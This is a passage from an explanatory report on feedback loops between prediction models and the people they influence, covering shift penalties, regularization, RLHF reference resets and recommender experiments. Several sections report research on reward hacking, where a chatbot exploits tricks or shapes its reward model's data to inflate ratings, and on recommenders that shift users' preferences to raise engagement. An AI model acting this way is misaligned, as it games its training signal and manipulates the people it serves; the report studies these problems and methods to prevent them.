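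Even a clear bend on the day of a switch wouldn't show that the new version had learned from its users. A new version may be better at some tasks, refuse different requests or write longer answers, and any of these could change what people ask. The loop explanation is especially hard to support for GPT-3.5, because OpenAI's documentation gave September 2021 as the end of the training data for these versions, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Text from people whom ChatGPT had influenced could therefore have reached these versions only through later fine-tuning. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that OpenAI may not have trained on the WildChat conversations, but their argument requires only that WildChat users resemble the users whose data OpenAI did use.

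People may also have moved some tasks between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the gap between the models in moral and political topics. GPT-4 was missing from the data for four months, and some of its users may have left or changed their habits in that time. Users who found the chatbot unhelpful probably stopped using it, which makes light users hard to compare with heavy ones.

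The biggest weakness in this evidence is that what people ask a chatbot may not reflect what they believe. Someone who discovers that a chatbot is good at writing sermons may send many more messages about religion without any change of faith. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped after new versions came out. Their analysis shows that users' messages can change when the model does, but it only weakly supports the claim that the models and their users were narrowing each other's ideas.

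### How large are the numbers in the theory?

Sourati and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of conformity, c, in Thejaswi and colleagues' model of writing style. In that model, a fixed shared model shrinks the variance between writers to (1 − c)² times its original value. If a chatbot's polishing works in the same way, Sourati and colleagues' reductions of 21–50% correspond to a conformity of about 0.11 to 0.29, well below the 0.8 in the example of Ana and Ben. But this estimate covers one round of editing and one feature of style, and the writers' own habits could change more or less than their polished texts.

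The experiment by Velez and colleagues gives a rough figure for sensitivity, ε. Suppose a chatbot's stance on a policy runs from 0 (always argues against it) to 1 (always argues for it), with an unmodified chatbot at ½. The covert chatbot was half a unit from neutral and moved opinion by 0.01, so ε is about 0.02. If everyone had the openly persuasive conversation instead, ε would be about 0.42. Suppose also that a developer keeps retraining the chatbot to match the share of its users who support the policy. As in the coin example, feedback multiplies any initial lean by 1/(1 − ε), which increases it by 2% with covert persuasion and 72% with open persuasion.

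So the strength of the loop depends heavily on how people use chatbots, and much less on how persuasive a chatbot can be in a debate. Both figures assume that people respond in proportion to the chatbot's stance and that the effects neither fade nor accumulate between rounds. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, the effect of a single conversation faded considerably, but the effect of repeated conversations over several years remains unmeasured. The covert chatbot also argued against its users, and one that agrees with them, as the withdrawn version of GPT-4o did, might have a different effect.

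The larger unknown is how much users' opinions change the model. None of these studies measures how much a chatbot's answers would shift if, say, 5% more of its users came to support a policy. The calculation above assumes that the answers would shift by the same amount. If they shifted only a tenth as much, even the open conversations would add only about 4% to the initial lean. The lock-in threshold also depends on this effect, because it multiplies users' trust in the chatbot by the chatbot's trust in each user, and the experiments bear only on users' trust. Developers could measure users' effect on a model by training two copies on feedback from groups whose opinions differ by a known amount. Törnberg and colleagues did this with simulated ratings and extreme audiences, so their results show that models can shift toward their users' opinions, but not how far deployed chatbots do.

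## What does a penalty on distribution shift do to the equilibrium?

A developer worried about a model's influence could add a shift penalty to the training objective, which makes the objective worse the more the model changes the population. The penalty can have no effect, or it can produce a model that makes no useful predictions, depending on what the developer penalizes, which baseline the developer measures change from, and whether the learner accounts for its own influence. The coin example from Perdomo and colleagues is simple enough to work through each case exactly. The coin and its unpenalized risk come from their paper, but the penalty calculations below are original to this report unless otherwise cited.

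As before, μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. If the bank predicts repayment with slope θ, the outcome has slope 0.1 + 0.3θ. Without a penalty, the stable slope is 0.143 and the optimal slope is 0.25.

### Penalizing the change in people

If the bank forecasts 50% for everyone, θ is zero and the slope of the outcome is 0.1. Any other model changes that slope by εθ. Squaring the change and giving it a weight of λ adds λε²θ² to the performative risk:

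PR(θ) + λε²θ² = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε + λε²)θ²

Influence-aware optimization minimizes this whole expression, which gives θ = μ/(1 − 2ε + λε²). If λ is 1/ε, or 3.33 here, the penalty exactly cancels the incentive to exaggerate, and the result is the stable slope, μ/(1 − ε). As λ increases further, the slope falls toward zero and the bank's forecasts approach 50% for everyone.

Naive retraining doesn't respond to this penalty. By the time the bank retrains, the shift has already happened, and the bank treats the new data as fixed, so the penalty is the same whichever model the bank picks next. A developer could add the term to the training code and see it in the logs, but it wouldn't change the model's parameters, and the stable slope would stay at 0.143 for any λ.

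The penalty also weakens as the influence weakens, because it contains ε². With the sensitivity of 0.02 estimated earlier for covert persuasion, λ would have to be 50 to bring the optimal slope down to the stable one, although the two would differ by only 2% without the penalty.

A large shift penalty makes the bank's forecasts useless because any distinction between the types changes how they behave. In other settings, the forecast that changes nothing can be true or false. In the earlier examples with a base rate of 70%, it is true for the drug company (70%) and false for the traffic service (30%). The same penalty, with an influence-aware forecaster and feedback of strength 0.3, gives these forecasts:

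| λ | Bank, better type repays | Company, patient recovers | Traffic service, road A is less busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 85.0% | 58.8% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 74.6% | 48.4% |
| 100 | 51.1% | 70.6% | 34.3% |
| No limit | 50% | 70% | 30% |

So the penalty makes the drug company honest but the traffic service dishonest. A developer can't tell which will happen without knowing how people respond to the forecast, and with that knowledge could calculate the forecast's effects directly.

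A penalty on shifts in the population's distribution also misses individual changes that cancel out, such as equal numbers of people switching sides in each direction. To count these changes, a developer would have to track individuals, as in the definition of performative power.

### Which baseline?

The calculation above measures change from the population without any model. A bank may have no data on that population. Suppose it starts keeping records only after deploying its first model, when the slope of the outcome is already 0.13. If it uses 0.13 as the baseline and makes λ very large, influence-aware optimization gives θ = 0.1, the model that produced the baseline. If the records start under the optimal model, the baseline is 0.175 and a large penalty keeps θ at 0.25. A strong enough penalty preserves whatever population the developer started from, even if an earlier model had already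 changed it.

An original baseline can also go out of date. Suppose the economy changes and the difference between the types doubles, raising μ from 0.1 to 0.2. A penalty that still measures from 0.1 counts this change as if the bank had caused it. With λ = 3.33, the bank chooses a slope of 0.143, but it would choose the new stable slope of 0.286 if the penalty measured from 0.2. If λ is above 6.67 and the bank may choose any slope, the best one is negative, which means the bank predicts that the better type is less likely to repay. This false forecast pushes the population back toward its old state, so the penalty rewards the steering it was meant to discourage.

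The natural fix is to use an estimate of what would have happened without the model, perhaps from people who never encountered it. But a small error in this estimate can matter a lot when the model has little influence, because the model has to change a great deal to move people to the slightly wrong target. If the estimated baseline is 0.01 too high, a very large penalty makes the bank aim for an outcome slope that is 0.01 too high, which requires a θ of 0.033. If ε is only 0.02, it requires a θ of 0.5, the most extreme forecast possible.

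### Penalizing the model

A developer can instead penalize the model's parameters, which for the coin adds λθ² to the loss. The bank controls θ directly, so this penalty affects naive retraining too. As with Hardt's penalty on large predictions, each round replaces the slope θ with (μ + εθ)/(1 + λ), and the stable slope is μ/(1 + λ − ε).

If λ equals ε, the stable slope is μ, so the model describes the original population exactly. But deploying the model still changes the population, raising the slope of the outcome to 0.13. The model is therefore miscalibrated. It predicts that 60% of the better type will repay, but 63% do.

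The influence-aware optimum under the same penalty is μ/(1 − 2ε + λ). The two learners compare as follows:

| λ | Naive: slope of prediction | Naive: slope of outcome | Influence-aware: slope of prediction | Influence-aware: slope of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.250 | 0.175 |
| 0.3 | 0.100 | 0.130 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.118 | 0.071 | 0.121 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.103 | 0.010 | 0.103 |

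For an influence-aware bank, a penalty on the parameters is equivalent to a penalty on the population's shift with a different weight, because the shift is εθ. The choice matters for a naive bank, which responds only to the penalty on parameters. With either penalty, the population returns to its original state only if the model stops distinguishing between the types.

### How large should the penalty be?

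Statisticians call a penalty on squared parameters a ridge penalty. *Optimal Regularization for Performative Learning* (Cyffers, Mirrokni and Mondelli, 2026) derives the best weight λ for this penalty when a model has many features and developers retrain it repeatedly. In the paper's setting, deploying a model adds a multiple of its coefficients to the true ones, and the multiple can differ between features. With unlimited data, uncorrelated features and the same multiple ε for every feature, the best λ is exactly ε, as in the coin example.

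"Best" here means most accurate on the original population, before anyone reacted. Cyffers and colleagues choose this test so that a model can't score better by steering the population. They acknowledge that this could mean ignoring real changes in society. For the coin, the penalty that is best on their test raises the loss on the bank's actual applicants from 0.2296 to 0.2340.

A single penalty works less well when feedback differs across features. Suppose two uncorrelated features both have a true coefficient of 1, with feedback of 0.1 on the first and 0.3 on the second. Retraining without a penalty inflates the coefficients to 1.11 and 1.43. Cyffers and colleagues' approximation for weak feedback sets the best penalty strength, λ, to the average feedback, 0.2, which gives coefficients of 0.91 and 1.11. These are much closer to 1 overall, but the penalty is too strong for the first feature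 and too weak for the second. When features are uncorrelated, the remaining error is roughly the variance of the feedback across them.

A ridge penalty also puts weight on features that have no effect of their own if they are correlated with a useful one, because the penalty is smaller for two moderate coefficients than for one large one. Suppose a useful feature has a true coefficient of 1 and feedback of 0.2, and an irrelevant feature has a correlation of 0.4 with it. The approximation lowers the best λ by 16%, from 0.2 to 0.168. Retraining then brings the useful coefficient back to about 1.005 but gives the irrelevant feature a coefficient of 0.067. The best penalty changes only slightly if people also respond to the irrelevant feature.

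If people's responses counteract the model, the best λ is negative. With ε = −0.3, the stable slope in the coin example is 0.077, which understates the original difference of 0.1 between the types. An ordinary penalty would shrink the slope further. A λ of −0.3 rewards larger parameters and brings the slope back up to 0.1, though the actual outcomes then have a slope of 0.07. A developer who added a standard penalty as a general precaution would therefore make the model less accurate about the original population.

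When a model has more features than examples, a ridge penalty is useful even without feedback, because it keeps the model from fitting noise. Self-fulfilling feedback then raises the best λ if the data contain little noise and lowers it if they contain a lot. Feedback also lowers the error that the best penalty can achieve on the original population, presumably because it strengthens real patterns that would otherwise be hard to detect in a small sample. But it raises the lowest achievable error on the changed population.

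No dataset records a real shift of this kind, so Cyffers and colleagues tested the theory by adding artificial feedback to records of house prices and law students' grades. With 4,000 examples per round, the best λ and the remaining error both rose as the feedback grew stronger. With only 100 examples per round from the law students, both fell as the feedback grew stronger. In a credit simulation with a small neural network, the best λ also rose with the strength of the feedback. These tests support the formulas, but a developer using them needs to know the direction of the feedback and roughly how strong it is.

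### When the optimal model is already cautious

For the coin, naive retraining settles at the optimal model when λ = −ε, which we get by setting μ/(1 + λ − ε) equal to μ/(1 − 2ε). If predictions are self-fulfilling, this penalty is negative, so it rewards the bank for exaggerating. If they are self-defeating, it is an ordinary positive penalty. With ε = −0.3, for example, a λ of 0.3 lowers the stable slope from 0.077 to the optimal 0.0625.

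When predictions are self-defeating, a developer should penalize large parameters to improve accuracy on the actual population, but reward them to improve accuracy on the original population. Advice to regularize more or less should therefore specify which population it is for.

*Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (Cyffers, Atif and colleagues, 2024) shows that the optimal model can resemble a penalized one in classification too. In its setting, people whom a classifier should reject change their features to look like people it should accept. With one feature x, the classifier's score is θx. These people raise x by sθ, where s is how strongly they respond, because a larger θ makes the feature more worth changing. Their score becomes θ(x + sθ) = θx + sθ². The extra sθ² moves them toward acceptance and grows with the square of θ, so the best classifier has a small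 θ even without an added penalty.

This differs from a ridge penalty because the extra term is inside the loss and affects only the people who should be rejected. Cyffers and colleagues prove that minimizing the performative risk here is equivalent to preparing for an adversary who can move those people's features up to a limit that grows with θ. They also prove an upper bound on the size of the optimal θ. When everyone can change all features equally easily, doubling s halves this bound, so a very strong response pushes the optimal classifier toward ignoring the features.

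For linear classifiers and common losses, the performative risk stays convex however strong the response is, but this result depends on responses making classification harder. The original coin example is the opposite case, because exaggerating the prediction lowers the loss there.

### Penalizing change since the last round

Developers often limit how far a model can move in one update. For the coin, the bank could add λ(θ′ − θ)², where θ is the current model and θ′ is the next. Retraining then gives

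θ′ = (μ + εθ + λθ)/(1 + λ)

The stable slope is still μ/(1 − ε), whatever λ is. At a fixed point the model isn't changing, so the penalty is zero, and a tiny change to the model would barely raise it. The penalty affects only how the model gets there. Each round now multiplies the distance from the stable slope by (ε + λ)/(1 + λ) instead of ε. With ε = 0.3 and λ = 10, this factor is 0.94, so cutting the distance a thousandfold takes 106 rounds instead of 6.

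An influence-aware bank also ends up where it would have without the penalty. Suppose it penalizes the squared change in the population since the previous round, with λ = 10, and starts from a slope of zero. It chooses slopes of 0.077, 0.130 and 0.167 in the first three rounds, and reaches 0.244 after ten, close to the unpenalized optimum of 0.25. Because the change is squared, moving people a given distance in ten equal steps incurs a tenth of the total penalty of moving them in one. This penalty doesn't affect naive retraining either, for the same reason that the other shift penalty doesn't.

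Slower updates can still be useful when retraining would otherwise overshoot. The coin's probabilities rule out strong feedback, but in a version where the slope can be any number, each round multiplies the distance from the stable slope by these factors:

| Feedback | No penalty | Penalty on change since last round, λ = 1 | Penalty on distance from zero, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
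| ε = −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| ε = 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

Retraining converges when the factor is between −1 and 1. With ε = −1.5, the slopes swing further each round, and penalizing change since the last round stops this once λ is above 0.25. With ε = 1.5, the slopes diverge in one direction. The same penalty slows the divergence but can't stop it, because (1.5 + λ)/(1 + λ) is above 1 for every positive λ. Penalizing distance from a fixed anchor can stop both kinds of divergence, but it also moves the stable slope.

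These results hold for squared penalties. A penalty on the absolute size of the change, λ|θ′ − θ|, can stop retraining early, because it penalizes even a tiny change in proportion to its size. The stopping point then depends on the initial value of θ. With ε = 0.3 and λ = 0.02, a bank that starts at 0.1 settles at 0.129 instead of 0.143.

### Moving the reference model

Developers who train chatbots on human preferences (RLHF) also choose between a fixed and a moving anchor. The penalty is usually the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's probabilities differ from those of a reference model. Developers may keep the original model as the reference throughout training, or replace it from time to time with the latest model, a step called a reference reset.

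With a fixed reference, the best model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(r/λ) and then rescaled, where r is the answer's reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the reference is reset to the current model after each round of training to the optimum, the multiplier after t rounds is e^(tr/λ). Training once with a fixed reference and a penalty of λ/t gives the same result. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) derives the same equivalence. Retraining on users' picks weakened the implied penalty in the same way.

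Suppose the original model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, raters give B a reward 1 higher, and λ is 1. With a fixed reference, B's share rises to 23% and stays there however often the developer retrains. If the developer instead resets the reference to the previous round's model each time, B's share rises to 23%, 45% and 69% in the first three rounds. It passes 99.9% by the tenth, even though λ never changes and the penalty keeps each model close to the one before.

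If users get used to B, so that its advantage grows by 0.01 for every percentage point it gains, B settles at 26% instead of 23% with a fixed reference. With resets, nothing limits the extra preference that the model has created, and that preference pushes B toward 100% sooner.

There are still good reasons to use resets. Huang and colleagues note that a fixed reference limits how much a model can improve unless the penalty is weak. In a case they construct, a simple training method with a weak penalty first makes the best answer extremely unlikely, even as the average reward rises, and then takes exponentially long to recover. With resets, the penalty can be strong in each round and the model still approaches the best possible reward. Huang and colleagues cite the training of DeepSeek's models as an example of resets, and find that the methods behind the Kimi models have a similar effect.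 In summarization experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, no weaker fixed penalty matched the results of resets, so the two approaches differ in practice even though their ideal end points are equivalent.

All of this assumes that the reward is worth maximizing and doesn't change. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves that preference training with resets brings the model closer each round to the optimum that the preferences imply. If the preferences contain errors, the model moves toward an optimum that reflects them. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) makes this point about direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of ranked answers without a separate reward model. It notes that errors the model learns from noisy ratings in one round become part of the next round's reference. In a feedback loop, the preferences can also include tastes that earlier models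 created, and a moving reference doesn't protect against those.

The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) therefore advises against refreshing a reference meant to preserve the original model's abilities. It recommends keeping the original reference and either using a stronger penalty or stopping training earlier. It describes refreshing every 100 steps or so as safe only for algorithms designed around a moving reference.

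### Can an anchor remove the extra equilibria?

When a loop has several equilibria, a fixed anchor can leave only one. The earlier bandwagon election had three, because forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% each came true. Suppose the pollster minimizes the squared error plus λ times the squared distance between the forecast and 50%. With λ = 0.2, all three equilibria remain, but the outer two move to 11% and 89%. When λ is above 0.5, only the equilibrium at 50% remains, and the pollster reaches it from any starting point.

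This follows from the contraction argument for ordinary retraining. A penalty of λ times the squared distance from a fixed model adds 2λ to the curvature γ, but doesn't change how strongly the data affect the loss. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/(γ + 2λ). If λ is large enough, this factor is below 1, and there can be only one stable model. A penalty on change since the last round doesn't remove equilibria. The pollster would still have them at 0%, 50% and 100%, and starting at 51% would still lead to 100%, but more slowly.

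Perdomo and colleagues use a fixed anchor for losses with no curvature, where retraining can alternate forever. They prove that if ε is below 1, a suitable weight makes retraining converge to a model whose performative risk exceeds the minimum by at most an amount proportional to √ε/(1 − ε). In the earlier example that alternated between −1 and 1, retraining with ε = 0.04, an anchor at 0.5 and λ = 0.1 settles at 0.42. The best model is 0, so the anchor makes retraining converge but introduces some bias.

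The anchor also determines which equilibrium is left. If the pollster anchors to 40% instead of 50%, with λ = 0.6, the forecast settles at 24% and the candidate gets 15% of the vote. Only one equilibrium remains, but its forecast is nine points too high, and the candidate loses badly because of the pollster's choice of anchor.

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, find the exact thresholds for a loop without any users, in which a language model gets a reward for answers that agree with its own other answers. Such training tends to make the model give one answer every time. They add a term of weight λ that pulls the model toward giving all n possible answers equally often. In a simplified version of the training, there are three cases:

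- If λ is below 1/n, one answer comes to dominate from almost any start.
- If λ is above n/(4(n − 1)), the model always ends up giving every answer equally often.
- Between these values, the starting point decides.

With ten answers, the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.278. When λ = 0.2 and one answer leads nine equally likely others, the leader's share settles at 76.5% if it starts above 23.5% and falls to 10% if it starts below. A weaker penalty is therefore enough to prevent collapse if it is applied early. As with the coin, a penalty strong enough to guarantee a single equilibrium leaves a model that gives every answer the same probability. The pull can keep the right answer from disappearing, but it can't correct a wrong majority, because it treats all answers alike and so preserves their order.

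These thresholds depend on details of the training code, so a weight that works in one system may do nothing in another. For example, developers often divide rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers. If they don't divide the pull as well, the weight needed to undo a collapse is 6.55 times as high in one of Hwang and Hwang's calculations and 2.07 times as high in another, which rewards agreement with the majority answer.

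In some loops with many equilibria, the first reference can affect which one training reaches, even if the reference later moves. Leal (2026) studied programs that learn small two-player games by playing against themselves in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*. Each game had a continuous range of equally good equilibria, such as different bluffing rates in a toy version of poker. When the first reference was a chosen equilibrium, training ended very close to it, even when the reference moved later, because nothing in the game favored one equilibrium over another. A fixed reference that wasn't an equilibrium produced strategies an opponent could exploit.

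When the population's response jumps, an anchor can't always create a stable point. In the earlier example, the outcome drops from 1 to 0 once the prediction reaches ½. With an anchor at ½ and λ = 1, retraining alternates between 0.25 and 0.75 instead of between 0 and 1, and no larger λ stops the alternation. Penalties are similarly limited when a model's actions change its environment. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a squared penalty on how often an agent takes each action in each situation makes retraining converge to an approximately stable policy. But *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this requires strong limits on how sensitively the environment responds, and that without them there may be no single stable policy.

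## Do penalties work when tested, and what do they cost?

Researchers have tested penalties on a model's influence mainly in simulations. In those simulations, the penalties reduced unwanted influence, but in a recommender they also reduced engagement considerably. No published field test appears to have penalized this influence directly. The closest experiments on real people changed how platforms rank content and measured the effects.

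### Penalizing a recommender for changing its users

A recommender that maximizes engagement over many steps can gain by making its users easier to satisfy, as in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes estimating these changes in users before deployment and training the recommender to avoid them.

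Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method infers them from choices. It assumes users follow a fixed choice rule, under which the chance of picking an item rises exponentially with its value to the user. A neural network takes a user's past recommendations and choices and estimates their preferences. Training adjusts the network until its estimates, combined with the choice rule, predict what users picked. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, a program has it make a recommendation to a simulated user, draws a choice from the predicted probabilities, adds that choice to the user's history and repeats. Another network uses later choices to estimate what users preferred before the current recommender influenced them.

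The method also needs a baseline, ideally the preferences people would develop if they could see all the content and choose freely. No such data exist, so Carroll and colleagues instead use the preferences users would develop under a recommender that shows random content, and call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". But a random recommender still influences people. In the simulation, it moved users' preferences in the opposite direction from the recommenders trained on engagement.

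The penalty measures how much less a user would have valued the chosen items under baseline preferences. There are two baselines, the user's initial preferences and the natural ones. In the experiments, the training objective was the sum of the items' values under the user's current preferences (engagement), initial preferences and natural preferences.

Each simulated user's preference was a direction on a circle, starting near 130°. Users drifted toward preferences that the content they expected to see would satisfy. Near two other points on the circle they chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them there. The table shows totals per user, averaged over 1,000 runs, for recommenders that maximized either the next choice or the whole sequence:

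| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Whole sequence, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next choice, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Whole sequence, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty cut the engagement of the recommender that planned ahead by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as "slightly lower". The sum rose, which is unsurprising because training maximized it. Their plots of users' preferences are better evidence that the penalty worked, and they show that it kept users closer to both baselines.

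The last row also shows a weakness in the measure. Engagement was 5.28, but the same items scored 6.21 under the users' initial preferences, so the measured "distance" from those preferences is −0.93. The penalty rewards content that suits users' initial preferences, which isn't quite the same as leaving people unchanged.

These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. When Carroll and colleagues trained on the learned model of users instead, the penalty reduced engagement by 14%, from 6.40 to 5.48, but still raised the sum from 3.36 to 15.52. They acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and that real people's preferences probably change in more complicated ways.

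### Changing real feeds

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative ways of ranking posts on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 participants over six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned participants to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of the alternatives, such as promoting constructive posts or adding news from reliable sources. Together, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between Democrats and Republicans by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

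The alternative rankings changed engagement only slightly. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. This suggests that a platform can depart from its usual ranking without losing close to 30% of its engagement, but these rankings weren't shift penalties. They were meant to change people's attitudes, which a shift penalty would discourage. The experiment also can't show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed and creators adapted.

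A second experiment shows how retraining can make a well-intended intervention backfire. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use by promoting videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to sleep between 1 and 5 a.m. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18% compared with a randomly chosen control group, and the increase in use lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

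The campaign probably increased use by giving the recommender new data. Some users turned out to like celebrity content that it had rarely shown them, and it kept recommending related videos afterwards. The randomized comparison establishes that use increased. Changes in the users' feeds support this explanation for the increase, but it is less certain. Adding a penalty to one part of a system could similarly have unexpected effects if another part keeps learning from the behaviour that follows.

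### Penalizing influence on a reward model

Chatbot developers often train a reward model, a second program that predicts how people would rate an answer, and then train the chatbot to score well with it. Some then collect ratings of the chatbot's new answers, retrain the reward model on them and repeat. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) study this loop in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. The chatbot influences the reward model by generating the reward model's training data, while the raters' preferences stay fixed.

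Let θ be the chatbot's parameters and w the reward model's. J(θ, w) is the average predicted rating of the chatbot's answers, minus the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model. L(θ, w) is the reward model's loss on ratings of those answers. Retraining chooses the w that minimizes L, so w depends on θ. The full effect of a small change to the chatbot is therefore

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂w) × (dw/dθ)

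Ordinary training uses only the first term, because it treats the reward model as fixed. To find dw/dθ, note that the slope of L with respect to w is zero after retraining and has to stay zero when θ changes. With one parameter in each model, this gives

dw/dθ = −(∂²L/∂w∂θ) / (∂²L/∂w²)

With many parameters, the division becomes multiplication by the inverse of a huge matrix. Gauthier and colleagues show that restoring the missing term amounts to correcting each answer's reward. The correction is how much training on that answer would change the predicted ratings of the chatbot's answers in general.

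Computing this exactly is too expensive for a large model, so they consider only how training on an answer changes that answer's own predicted rating. With squared error, retraining moves the prediction toward the human rating, and the correction is

−λ × s × (predicted rating − human rating)

where s measures how sensitive the prediction is to the reward model's parameters. Suppose the reward model predicts 8 for answer A, which people would rate 5, and 6 for answer B, which people would rate 7. Ordinary training favours A. If λs is 1, the corrected scores are 5 and 7, so training favours B.

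In this example, the corrected scores are the human ratings, so this version requires a human rating of every candidate answer. Developers build reward models to avoid collecting those ratings. Gauthier and colleagues therefore also propose a "lookahead" version, which compares the last two versions of the reward model. If an answer's predicted rating fell in the latest update, the method treats the new rating as still too high.

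The simplification may also make the method safer. J contains predicted ratings, not true ones, so the full term can reward a chatbot for generating data that make the reward model overrate its answers. The simplified term always pushes toward the human rating.

### Results for the reward-model penalty

In a small simulation, each "answer" was a list of ten numbers, and its true quality peaked at one point. Ordinary training approached the peak and then drifted away, while training with the penalty reached it. Using a bigger reward model or keeping all past ratings, instead of only the latest 50, was simpler and also largely solved the problem. Keeping the latest 500 didn't reliably help. A developer who can make either change may not need the penalty.

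The test on a language model used Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, for 500 rounds with one prompt each. In each round the model wrote eight short answers, and training reinforced the one with the highest score. No people took part. A frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B supplied the "human" preferences, favouring whichever answers it found more probable. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained models' answers to 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods:

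| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the true preferences vs ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction vs ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first result overstates what a developer could expect, because the correction had access to the true preferences when choosing among answers and ordinary training didn't. The lookahead comparison is fairer, but it shows only a small advantage. That advantage is significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.029), but each method was trained with only one random seed, so the test doesn't account for differences between training runs. Scores on general knowledge tests barely changed, which suggests the correction didn't make the model less capable.

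*Evolving penalties* address the same problem more directly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that finds tricks the chatbot uses to raise its predicted rating, such as asking several questions at once, and penalizes each one. In simulated conversations, training on the reward model alone first improved and then worsened performance on a separate evaluation, while predicted ratings kept rising. With the penalties, performance stayed high. The method doesn't require calculating how the chatbot influences the reward model, but a person or a system has to recognize each trick.

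Neither method deals with changes in the raters. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on "Love" reactions from users of Meta's chatbot, combined with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. If the chatbot changed users' tastes, an accurate reward model would learn the new ones. Gauthier and colleagues' correction would then push the chatbot toward those tastes, because it corrects only errors in predicting the ratings.

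### Can a developer estimate how people respond?

A penalty on shift in the population works only as well as that shift can be estimated. People's choices alone may not reveal it, because different preferences can lead to the same choices. Zheng and Zhao (2025) explain in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* that ordinary product tests can also mislead. A new recommender in a small trial learns from data that the existing one has shaped, so the trial often underestimates how well the new recommender would perform if everyone used it.

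Simulated users can be good enough for some tests. In *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) built simulated users for YouTube Music that reliably predicted how new methods of learning newcomers' tastes would perform on key measures. But predicting how people respond to a sign-up process is much easier than predicting how their tastes will change over months.

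In Carroll and colleagues' 2022 results, a learned model of users correctly ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one. But the model estimated the value of the unpenalized recommender trained on it, as judged by users' natural preferences, at 1.48, when the true value was −1.83. An estimate like this could help a developer choose between two recommenders, but it would be a poor basis for declaring either harmless. Randomly assigning users to different versions and following them for a long time would give a more trustworthy estimate, though the slow changes that matter most would take the longest to measure.

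### Mistaken beliefs and true information

A shift penalty penalizes any shift away from existing opinion, even when that opinion is wrong. Suppose 70 out of 100 people wrongly believe that a medicine is safe to take with alcohol, and a chatbot could correct 30 of them. Let d be the share of the 100 people it corrects. If the developer maximizes d − λd² with λ = 5, the best d is 0.1, so the chatbot corrects only 10 people and leaves 60 mistaken. The penalty would be the same if it misled 10 people instead.

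Measuring change from what people would have believed without the chatbot, as natural preference shifts are meant to do, partly solves this problem. If a public health campaign would have corrected the same 30 people anyway, the penalty no longer discourages the chatbot from correcting them. But it still discourages corrections that only the chatbot would have made, which is when accurate information is most valuable.

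A better approach is to restrict the methods a chatbot may use to change minds, rather than how much it may change them. Costello and colleagues, for example, told their chatbot to use only accurate information. Such a rule would allow the warning about alcohol and forbid the corresponding lie. It wouldn't stop a chatbot from misleading people with a one-sided selection of true facts, and it doesn't help with matters of taste, so a shift penalty might still be useful there.

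Accurate information can also have drawbacks. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, adding reliable news reduced partisan hostility by 0.044 standard deviations, but it worsened people's reported experiences and had no significant effect on their knowledge of the news. A developer can't assume that a shift is good because the content that caused it was factual.

### Changes that cancel out

A penalty on changes in the population's distribution misses individual changes that offset each other. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 penalty counts them because it measures change person by person. Suppose preferences and content are each either +1 or −1, and an item's value to a person is the product of the two. A recommender shifts Ana's preference from −1 to +1 and shows her +1 content, and shifts Ben's from +1 to −1 and shows him −1 content. Each now values the content at 1 but would have valued it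 at −1 before. Each therefore adds 2 to the penalty, even though the population still has one person with each preference.

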